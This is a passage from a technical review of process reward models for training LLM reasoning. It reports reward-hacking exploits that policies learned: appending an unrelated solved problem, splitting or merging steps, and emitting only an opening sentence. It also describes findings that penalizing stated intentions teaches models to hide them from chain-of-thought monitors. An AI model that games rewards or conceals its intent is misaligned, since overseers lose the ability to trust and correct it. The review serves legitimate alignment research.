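| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper contradicts itself about unrelated questions. Its main text says the Skywork PRM reliably catches them, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely misses them. The averages in its appendix, shown here, indicate the opposite, and a typical drop of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.20. Until the team resolves this, the claim that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots is unreliable. Neither PRM, however, catches every kind of corruption.

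The team also found that 100 optimized tokens could raise the smallest Skywork PRM's average score on eight unseen flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Similar sequences, however, barely affected the larger Skywork PRM and lowered the Qwen PRM's score.

The training test used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so it got a high score, and there were no other steps to lower the minimum.

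To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions had averaged 0.246. The trained policy's averaged 0.641, and after rephrasing they averaged 0.472:

total gain: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

lost through rephrasing: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share lost: 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

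The researchers attribute this 43% to style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost nothing during training. The rephrased text may also have kept some of the rewarded style, such as its layout, which would make 43% too low. Rephrasing could lower scores by itself, but in the first test it lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average.

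The rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 for work that was almost always wrong are clear evidence of hacking. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve hardly any AIME problems. When every attempt in a group is wrong, even a perfect answer check gives them all the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing. A run with a verifiable reward would have shown how much the policy could have improved on these problems. The training test also covered only one weak policy and two PRMs, so it doesn't show how often hacking happens with stronger policies or easier problems.

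An ICML summary of *Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs are closer to fluency detectors than to reasoning checkers. That fits the Skywork result. The Qwen PRM's high score for the opening sentence is a different problem. The sentence isn't wrong, but the reward should also have required an answer.

### ScalePRM's voted labels and training results

A PRM can also be a better training reward than an answer key. *ScalePRM*, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, achieved this with step labels made without an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Qwen3-32B then checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step's label. For training, the team kept a written check that agreed with the vote on every step.

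The researchers labelled 788 steps without seeing the votes. Their labels matched the votes on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The PRM trained on voted labels without written rationales reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench. When the checker was given the correct answer, the resulting PRM scored slightly lower, at 66.4. The researchers found that the checker then judged steps by the outcome, accepting flawed steps in solutions with right answers and rejecting sound steps in solutions with wrong ones.

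The version that writes a rationale before each verdict scored only 65.7 on ProcessBench but worked better in training than the version without rationales. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first learned a fixed format from 113,000 worked solutions and then trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems. Its average score across six mathematics tests was 34.5% before reinforcement learning. It rose to 43.9% with verifiable rewards, 44.1% with the PRM without rationales, and 47.4% with the PRM that writes them.

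On two of the six tests, which are AIME sets of 30 problems each, the lead over verifiable rewards was just one problem. But averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the lead across all six tests was about the same, at 45.2% to 41.4%. Random rewards brought no improvement. Rewarding agreement with the most common of 16 answers worked at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

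The 47.4% result didn't come from separate rewards for the steps. The PRM checked each step and then gave a verdict on the final answer, and only that verdict entered the reward:

reward = f · y

Here y is 1 if the verdict is positive, f is 1 if the solution follows the required format, and each is 0 otherwise. In a separate comparison on three of the tests, a method that used the step verdicts to decide which steps to reinforce reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for this reward. Step verdicts can therefore help, but they also created new exploits.

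### ScalePRM's three exploits

Before the team added the format condition, the reward was just y, and the policies learned to attempt the problem, then append an unrelated one they could solve. In one problem, the correct answer was 204, the number of minutes a woman's walk takes. The policy answered with her speed, 2.5 kilometers per hour, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the PRM gave the response a reward of 1.0. With either PRM, rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. Training with an ORM built from the same data also collapsed, though not until about step 400, so step scoring was not the cause.

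The format rule that stopped this requires exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result, and no text after the answer. The rule does not make the PRM any better at matching solutions to problems. A similar rule would have given the empty opening sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment a reward of zero, because it has no answer.

The second exploit was splitting steps. It appeared when the team mixed the share of correct steps into the reward:

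reward = f · (0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y)

where k of the n steps are correct according to the PRM. A failed solution with one wrong step out of four gets 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy spreads the same work over 12 steps and only one is wrong, it gets about 0.37. That looks like a small gain, but GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. If three failed solutions get 0.30 and the fourth gets 0.37, the fourth has an advantage of about 1.73, as large as if it were the only right solution of the four. In one of the paper's examples, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, with the same final answer.

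Without a penalty on the number of steps, splitting also undermined the method that had reached 44.0%. This method doesn't penalize steps marked correct in a failed solution. As the solutions grew longer, the PRM marked few steps as wrong, so a failed solution could avoid most of its penalty.

The opposite exploit, merging steps, came from a formula that divides each step's reward by the number of steps:

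step reward = c / K

where c is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and K is the number of steps in the solution. In a correct ten-step solution, each step gets 0.1. Training also credits each step with the rewards of the steps after it, so the first step's total is 1.0, but the last step gets only 0.1. If the policy puts everything into one step, all of its text gets 1.0. The PRM still tried to divide the merged text into smaller steps, but it usually marked the first piece correct, and that was enough for a positive reward.

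*ScalePRM* tested only mathematics, and its PRMs stayed fixed while the policy learned. Its success also depended on a policy that, unlike Tiwari and colleagues', could already solve many of the problems.

### Too much credit for wrong steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace some hacking to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps count as correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A PRM trained on such data tends to accept too many steps. On PRMBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepts 69.3% of wrong steps and rejects only 4.3% of correct ones.

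Accepting wrong work does more lasting damage than rejecting good work. Suppose a reward model gives each solution a yes or no, and best-of-N picks at random among those that get a yes. If p is the share of solutions that are right, α is the share of wrong solutions that get a yes, and every right solution gets a yes, then with many samples the chance of picking a right one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

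With p at 20% and α at 50%, that chance never rises above one in three, however many solutions the policy writes. If the reward model instead rejects half of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones, sampling more solutions eventually produces a correct one that it accepts.

Training magnifies errors in step scores. Under a standard objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the best policy multiplies each step's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/b), where r is the step's reward and b is the strength of the penalty. If b is 0.1 and a wrong step's reward is 0.5 too high, the step becomes about 150 times more likely, relative to its alternatives, than it would be with the correct reward.

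Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a PRM to score the correct step higher in pairs of steps that follow the same beginning. For harder pairs, it uses a later step from the same solution as the wrong one, because that step comes too early. This cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps that it rejects from 4.3% to 12.7%. Treating valid later steps as wrong may have taught the PRM to mark down sound solutions that skip ahead.

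The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each PRM as the reward. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original PRM. On MATH-500, the scores were 15.8% and 14.2%. The PRISM-trained policy did slightly worse on two of the other tests, and neither policy solved any AIME problems. The comparison doesn't include the policy's accuracy before training, so we can't tell whether either PRM improved it.

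### Stress tests

Shihab and colleagues edited solutions without changing their answers and measured whether PRMs scored them higher. They tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions. The table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth of its original value:

| PRM | Extra restatements or checks | Reordered steps | Words such as "clearly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
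| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The RLHFlow PRM is the most stable, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness (0.10, compared with 0.43 for the Qwen PRM). The rates also count small changes, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.12. Reordering was the least reliable test, since human annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked to be invalid. The team removed the invalid cases it found, but the annotators checked only a sample of 500.

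These results seem to conflict with those of Tiwari and colleagues, who found that extra words and reordering hardly changed the scores. But Tiwari and colleagues edited text within existing steps, while Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and moved them around. The rule for combining scores also matters, because new steps can raise an average but not the minimum, which Tiwari and colleagues used for the Qwen PRM.

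In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) compared averaging step scores with taking the minimum. They searched for edits that made a right answer wrong but still raised the score, keeping only the strongest edit of each type and size to avoid collecting many versions of the same trick. On GSM8K solutions scored by the Qwen PRM, the search found 44 such edits under averaging, with a largest gain of 0.294, and only one under the minimum. A control with plain padding and a wrong final number worked just as well, so the padding didn't need to sound persuasive.

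On MATH-500, the minimum offered less protection than expected from those figures. The search still found 19 exploits under the minimum, compared with 41 under averaging, although the largest gain was 0.020 rather than 0.232.

Further training on the exploits partly repaired the Qwen PRM. Among problems held out of this training, the share with at least one exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Exploits found by random search worked just as well for the repair, so the elaborate search is mainly useful for cataloguing weaknesses.

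Finding and fixing most of a reward model's weaknesses doesn't limit how severe the remaining ones can be. In a simulation where Shihab and Afrin knew the severity of every weakness, fixing 96% of the categories of weakness left one that was still 62% as severe as the original worst case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that reward models usually rely on several superficial features at once, so correcting one can shift the optimization to another.

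### Faults in the scorer and faults in the formula

One way to locate the fault is to imagine a PRM that judges every step perfectly and ask whether the exploit would still pay:

| Exploit | Would it pay with a perfect PRM? | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating correct steps when scores are summed | Yes, each repetition adds to the total | Formula |
| Adding or splitting steps when scores are averaged | Yes, more correct steps dilute a wrong one | Formula |
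| Merging a correct solution into one step when rewards are divided by step count | Yes, all of the text gets the full reward | Formula |
| Writing only an opening sentence under the minimum | Yes, the sentence contains no error | Formula |
| Appending a solved problem | No, it doesn't answer the question | Scorer |
| Imitating the style of good reasoning | No, style doesn't make a step correct | Scorer |
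| Reordering steps without breaking the logic | No, the steps are as sound as before | Scorer |

A higher ProcessBench F1 would not fix faults in the formula that turns step scores into a reward, because a policy can exploit those faults even when every step is judged correctly. Changing the formula can remove these exploits, but it can also create new ones. Min-form rewards, which base the reward on the lowest step score, remove the benefit of padding but still need a separate check that the policy has answered the question. No formula can show the policy that a step is wrong if the PRM scores it as right.

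## Training designs that limit the gaming

Researchers have tried to stop this gaming by changing the formula that turns step scores into a reward, and by changing the PRM itself. Most of the methods that work also give the policy a verifiable reward, which limits them to problems with a known answer.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* proposed PURE, a training method that values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Summing the step scores instead can favor a longer solution that contains a bad step. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher sum than one with scores of 0.8 and 0.8 (1.9 to 1.6), but a lower minimum (0.1 to 0.8).

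Training also has to divide the credit among the steps. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, PURE gives step t the return

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

When training uses the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. In one training example, a wrong solution had three steps of planning followed by six of working. With the sum, the update made the planning more probable and the flawed working less probable, so a policy could learn to plan without ever solving anything. With the minimum, all nine steps became less probable, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

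PURE needs no new training code, because it reweights the scores and then adds them up as usual:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

With T at 0.1, the paper's setting, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, which add up to roughly 0.1. In a blog post about the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they didn't multiply the scores because their PRM's scores can be negative and because a product shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

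They trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, with a PRM built from PRM800K's human labels. The runs that combined both kinds of reward used known answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests, as printed in the paper:

| Policy | Before training | Step scores only | Verifiable rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
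| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The 49.3 average for step scores alone looks like an arithmetic slip. The five scores behind it average 48.3, which only ties with verifiable rewards. The combined reward's 53.3 average depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the combined reward beat verifiable rewards by less than a point. The gains for the other two policies don't depend on a single test, so they are better evidence that the combination helps.

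The effect on stability is much clearer. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the team mixed in verifiable rewards, and by step 80 the policy was worse than before training. With the minimum score, the policy reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as with verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps. But the runs without known answers still ended in hacking. In one of them, the policy began giving the empty or irrelevant replies described earlier at step 270. These replies contain no bad step for the minimum to penalize. Including known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this, and training stayed stable for 500 steps.

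Verifiable rewards didn't remove every risk. Doubling the weight of the step scores led the policy to write long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to solutions that a repetition detector flagged didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

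### Clipping and differencing

An earlier paper, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, kept the sum of step scores but limited how large it could get. Training a small Qwen model on final answers raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When the researchers added step scores to the same reward without the limit, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. As training went on, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

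One fix, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

min(r_t − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold gets no reward, so repeating it adds nothing to the total. The other fix, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the step before the final one keeps its full score and the final step gets no process reward. If the steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and extra steps in the middle wouldn't change the total.

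With both fixes, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. The fixes therefore mostly prevented harm and added little benefit.

### Reward shaping

Delta leaves the first step's score in the total, so a policy can still gain a little from an opening that the PRM likes. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, can remove even that incentive. Over a solution of T steps, its discounted bonuses of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) add up to

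Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

When the discounted bonuses are added up, all the ratings between the first and the last cancel. For example, the first step's bonus contains +γΦ(s_1), and the second step's contains −γΦ(s_1) after discounting. Φ(s_0), the rating of the question before any work, is the same for every solution. If Φ is also zero for every finished solution, all solutions to a question get the same total bonus, −Φ(s_0). Adding the same amount to every total can't change which solution has the highest total, so the best policy stays the same however bad the ratings are.

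The bonus still affects learning because it changes which steps get credit. With γ at 1, the rewards from position s onward add up to R − Φ(s), where R is the reward for the final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer and R is 1, the steps after a position rated 0.2 earn 0.8, while the steps after a position rated 0.9 earn only 0.1. Good ratings therefore give more credit to the steps that turned a weak solution into a correct one, but bad ratings can slow learning.

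Ordinary PRM scores don't have this form. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, give two ways to convert them. The simpler one subtracts the solution's average step score from each score:

F′_t = F_t − F̄

The wrong solution to the pencil problem has step scores of 0.95, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.60, which average 0.5875. Subtracting this average from each score gives about 0.36, −0.49, 0.11 and 0.01. The step with the subtraction error still scores far below the others, but the total is now zero, however many restatements the policy adds. The other method, ADOPS, adjusts step rewards only where needed to keep wrong solutions from receiving as much reward as right ones.

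Forbes and colleagues tested both new methods on the roughly 84,000 solutions in Zeng and colleagues' multi-subject dataset, where each step is labeled 1 or −1. With plain sums, 3.2% of all solutions were wrong but had the highest total reward for their question. Another 44.8% were right but didn't have the highest total, although many of these may have had a lower total than a right solution with more steps. With Delta, the figures were 13.5% and 0.6%. With either new method, both were zero.

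For the subtraction method, that result follows from the algebra, because if the step rewards always add up to zero, only the answer can affect the ranking. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether policies learn faster or reason better with these rewards. The method also keeps any flaws in the verifiable reward, so a policy that reaches right answers through bad reasoning is still optimal.

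### Conditional Reward Modeling

*Linking Process to Outcome* changes the PRM so that its step scores combine into a prediction of the final outcome. Its method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains the PRM to estimate h_t, the probability that step t takes the solution off the path to the right answer, given that the earlier steps haven't. The probability that a solution of T steps is right is then

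S_T = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

and each step's reward is log(1 − h_t). If h is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10 over three steps, S_T is about 0.34. The rewards are −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11, so the middle step takes most of the blame. No reward is ever positive, so a policy can't raise the total by restating things it has already established.

The paper derives this reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the rating, and cites the guarantee that shaping won't change the best policy. That guarantee requires all finished solutions to have the same final rating, but these rewards add up to log S_T, which differs between solutions. A policy can therefore still gain by making the PRM overestimate a solution's chance of success, so the support for CRM comes from its experiments rather than from the guarantee.

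Those experiments are encouraging. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the averages of the published scores:

| Reward | No known answers | With known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward alone | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

CRM without known answers beat verifiable rewards by almost five points on average across six tests. Part of this lead comes from AIME 2024, where the CRM policy solved 13 of 30 problems and the policy trained on verifiable rewards solved 9. Adding verifiable rewards to CRM lowered its result there to 10, which suggests that luck played a part. On the other five tests, CRM led by about three points on average.

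The logarithm alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers applied it to an ordinary PRM's scores, the policy's responses became very short and its accuracy stayed low. The link to the outcome isn't enough either. Without labels for the first wrong step, CRM's best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, and a tenth of those labels raised it to 47.6%. The labels came from the *Math-Shepherd* data, so CRM needed known answers to build the PRM, though not to train the policy.

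### Filtering the training samples

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep step scores out of the reward. In their method, PROF, the policy generates more solutions than the update will use, and the PRM helps choose which ones to keep. PROF tries to balance right and wrong solutions. If the policy generates six right solutions and two wrong ones for a problem, and the update uses four, PROF keeps both wrong solutions and the two right ones with the highest average step scores. It also ranks solutions lower if they have only one step or very many. GRPO then rewards the four solutions based only on their final answers.

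With this design, a wrong solution can't earn a positive reward, whatever its PRM score. The PRM still has some influence, because correct solutions with low scores are dropped and so never reinforced. A policy could therefore drift towards a style that the PRM scores highly, but only while still getting the answers right.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO on final answers averaged 49.9% on five tests. Adding the average step score to the reward lowered this to 47.3%, and the policy's responses became long and repetitive. PROF reached 51.7%, and still reached 51.0% with a much weaker PRM, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model.

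The results for Llama-3.2-3B were more mixed. Plain GRPO reached 23.6% accuracy, and adding step scores to the reward cut this to 15.7%. PROF reached 25.4% when it selected incorrect solutions at random, but only 22.7% when it used the PRM to select both correct and incorrect solutions. The PRM was trained on solutions from Qwen models, so its scores were probably less reliable for Llama's solutions.

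PROF's effect on the reasoning is modest. The team used Claude to judge 2,000 solutions from the untrained policy, and it found flaws in 26% of those with right answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping half at random would remove about 50%. About 18% of the solutions kept were therefore still flawed. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of PROF's solutions with right answers, compared with 8% of GRPO's.

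PROF also needs extra computation because it generates and scores solutions that it then discards. It still beat GRPO by almost two points when both used the same amount of computation.

### Correcting for length

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists length bias and distribution shift among the causes of reward hacking. Distribution shift occurs when the policy's outputs move away from the text the PRM was trained on. Both are faults in the PRM, so fixing them requires changing it.

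Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, measured length bias by duplicating text within steps or having a language model rewrite them at greater length, without changing their meaning. The PRM tended to score the longer versions higher. Their correction is

r* = r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − αℓ

where r is the PRM's score, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and α sets a simple penalty for length. A second model, the bias estimator, outputs b, which the function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1. The constant c controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract. During training, the PRM pays a penalty if its scores correlate with length, while the estimator earns a bonus if its output does. The estimator also sees a noisy version of the text, which makes it harder for it to judge the mathematics.

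In a best-of-16 test on solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CoLD raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 49.2% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 tokens. The length penalty alone shortened them to 495 tokens but didn't improve accuracy. On solutions from two weaker models, CoLD raised MATH-500 accuracy by one percentage point or less.

There is less evidence from training. The team used CoLD in one reinforcement learning experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy tested on MATH-500, and reports higher accuracy and shorter output. CoLD also doesn't address step splitting. If α is 0.001 per token, a 200-token step loses 0.2, but if the policy splits it into two 100-token steps, each loses only 0.1. Splitting could therefore raise the score under the minimum rule.

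### Updating the PRM during training

The PRMs in PURE, PROF and CRM stay fixed while the policy changes. Updating them with fresh step labels would be very expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, which avoids this expense by using a scorer that learns only from final answers.

The scorer comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It is a language model π_φ, and the reward for each token compares the probability it gives that token with the probability from a reference model:

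r(y_t) = β · log [ π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) ]

A token's reward is positive if the scorer assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. With β at 0.05, a token to which the scorer assigns twice the reference model's probability gets a reward of about 0.035. Training raises the sum of these rewards for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest.

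In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four solutions per problem and a fixed checker grades the answers. PRIME updates the scorer on these results, then trains the policy on the scorer's token rewards and the answer reward together. The scorer therefore keeps learning from the policy's latest solutions, including any new tricks that lead to wrong answers.

The researchers also ran PRIME with a scorer trained in advance and then frozen. At first it accurately told right solutions from wrong ones, but it got worse as the policy changed, while the updated scorers got better. Surprisingly, starting the scorer as a copy of the policy worked better than starting from one trained on 500,000 extra solutions, perhaps because the copy had seen only the policy's own kind of text.

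After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on five mathematics and two programming tests. The paper reports an average of 36.9% for the same training with only the answer reward, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead is about 3 points instead of 4. With three other training algorithms, PRIME added 1.7 to 3.6 points.

It's less clear that the token rewards identify good steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* tested a frozen scorer of this type in beam search, where it did much worse than an ordinary PRM. With the largest search budget and scorers of 1.5 billion parameters, the frozen scorer reached 47.5% on MATH-500 and the ordinary PRM reached 58.0%.

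### Which methods need a known answer

The table shows which methods could be used to train a policy on work without an answer key, such as legal memos:

| Method | Known answers while the policy trains | Tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| PURE | Optional, but hacking set in without them | None |
| Forbes and colleagues' shaping | Required | Ranking of existing solutions in 14 subjects |
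| PROF | Required | None |
| CRM | Optional | Best-of-N in five subjects |
| CoLD | Not needed for the correction | Best-of-N in several subjects |
| PRIME | Required | Training on programming problems |

Programming is the easiest field to add because tests can replace an answer key. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists another method for code, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. For agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only where the outcome is a plain success or failure. That paper trains a similar scorer on pairs of attempts, which requires only a ranking of the two attempts in each pair.

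CRM is the strongest candidate for tasks without reference answers, but outside mathematics it has been tested only by choosing among finished solutions. Given 16 solutions to each history question, it picked a correct one 50.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% for an ordinary PRM. Nobody optimized a policy against CRM in these subjects, so the results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

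PURE's result with 800 known answers suggests that experts could supply answers for a small share of the problems while step scores cover the rest. In that experiment, though, the problems with and without answers came from the same set, so a trick that failed on one group would usually fail on the other. If only the easy problems have known answers, a policy could learn to solve those properly and still game the PRM on the rest.

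## Whether scored reasoning stays readable and honest

Step scores influence the text that people read to learn how a model reached its answer. That text may be hard to follow, and even clear text may be unfaithful, meaning that its steps don't fully match the computation that produced the answer. PRM training could make reasoning clearer and more faithful, or only clearer, and no published experiment appears to have measured which happens.

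### The safety case for step scores

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued that scoring steps is safer than scoring answers because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model trained only on answers gets the same reward for any reasoning that reaches the right answer, and in the worst case it learns to exploit the difference between a right answer and good behavior. They also expected step scoring to produce reasoning that people can interpret. Their labelling rules encouraged this, since annotators could accept a step only if its computations were easy to verify, and a correct step that was hard to verify counted as negative.

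Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Competition gives developers a reason to avoid such methods. In the mathematics tests, the PRM picked right answers more often than the ORM, so Lightman and colleagues described the tax as negative and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt the safer method. They added that nobody knew how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

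Their experiment tested only part of this argument. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, and the PRM only chose among the finished ones. The team never trained the model on the PRM's scores, so the results show that step labels can produce a better selector, but not that a policy trained on step scores writes clearer or more honest reasoning.

Later results on the alignment tax are mixed. In Lee and colleagues' test across 14 subjects, the generative ORM beat the generative PRM by almost four points, so the tax was positive there. When researchers trained policies on mathematics, some PRM rewards did better than verifiable rewards, but plain sums of step scores made training collapse. The accuracy comparison also leaves out what developers pay for step labels.

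Uesato and colleagues trained a policy with step scores, and it made fewer reasoning errors than policies trained directly on final answers. They hoped that comprehensible reasoning would eventually help people detect deceptive strategies. But their raters looked for steps that were incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. A step can pass that test even if the model didn't use it to get the answer.

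### Training pressure on written reasoning

The main objection is that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks right. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, rephrasing removed about 43% of a policy's gain in score, which suggests that this can happen with PRMs. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning does not stop most of the misbehavior and makes the model hide its intent.

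*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", or for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. The Forum also declines to recommend publishing models' internal reasoning, because public attention could push developers to tidy it up.

The brief treats process supervision, meaning training on feedback about each step, as a possible exception. It accepts that future research may favor this kind of training even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. That trade would be reasonable if the main danger were a bad calculation, such as one in a bridge design, but not if it were a model that concealed its aims.

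OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, at the scale developers were then using, did not appear to make models' reasoning meaningfully less useful for monitoring. That finding is about reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is rewarded for each written step.

### Scoring correctness and scoring intentions

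OpenAI's March 2025 finding is about stated intentions, while most PRMs score correctness. Suppose one model writes "48 − 15 = 36" and another writes "I'll change the test so that my program passes", and a scorer penalizes both. The first model can avoid the penalty by subtracting correctly, but the second can avoid it by leaving out the sentence and changing the test anyway. A scorer given only the text can't tell whether the second model has stopped cheating or just stopped mentioning it.

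The finding is therefore weak evidence against a PRM that checks arithmetic, because correcting the step is often the easiest way to raise the score. It applies more directly to subjects where the PRM can't check a claim. For example, a policy can make a legal argument sound more certain without improving its reasoning, and a PRM that can't check the argument may reward the change.

With agents, the two kinds of scoring overlap. An agent's steps include plans, and a PRM that judges whether each step is appropriate would probably mark down a stated plan to cheat. This would pressure the policy to hide its intentions, even if the developer wanted only to score the quality of the work.

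Correctness scores can also discourage a policy from admitting mistakes, because the first-error rule penalizes even mistakes that the solution later corrects. The policy can raise its reward by making fewer mistakes, as intended, or by correcting them before it writes anything, in which case the reader loses a sign that the calculation was unreliable. This follows from how the reward works, but experiments would have to show how often it happens.

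### Why a step score can't measure honesty

A PRM's score depends only on the question and the written steps, so identical text gets an identical score, however the model produced it. The pencil problem, with invented scores, shows the consequence:

| How the model got its number | What it writes | Faithful? | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 from 48 correctly | 48 − 15 = 33 | Yes | 0.95 |
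| Recalls the final answer, 11, and works backwards to 33 | 48 − 15 = 33 | No | 0.95 |
| Subtracts incorrectly and writes down the result | 48 − 15 = 36 | Yes | 0.10 |

The score separates right steps from wrong ones, but it gives both a faithful step and an unfaithful step its highest score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* argues more generally that a reward model that reads only generated text can't tell genuine reasoning from a justification constructed afterwards. The survey describes one attempt to overcome this by also giving the reward model information about which internal states influenced the output. It adds that faithfulness is hard to restore once a model has lost it.

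The second row of the table is a realistic case. Mang and colleagues found that a model often had some access to the right answer before it wrote any reasoning. A PRM can penalize the resulting Miracle Steps because the text visibly doesn't support the answer. Training might then teach the policy to derive the answer properly, or to write a more convincing derivation for an answer it already had.

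For many users the difference doesn't matter. A student can learn from a valid proof even if its author guessed the result first. But it matters to someone investigating why an agent deleted a file, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would mislead them.

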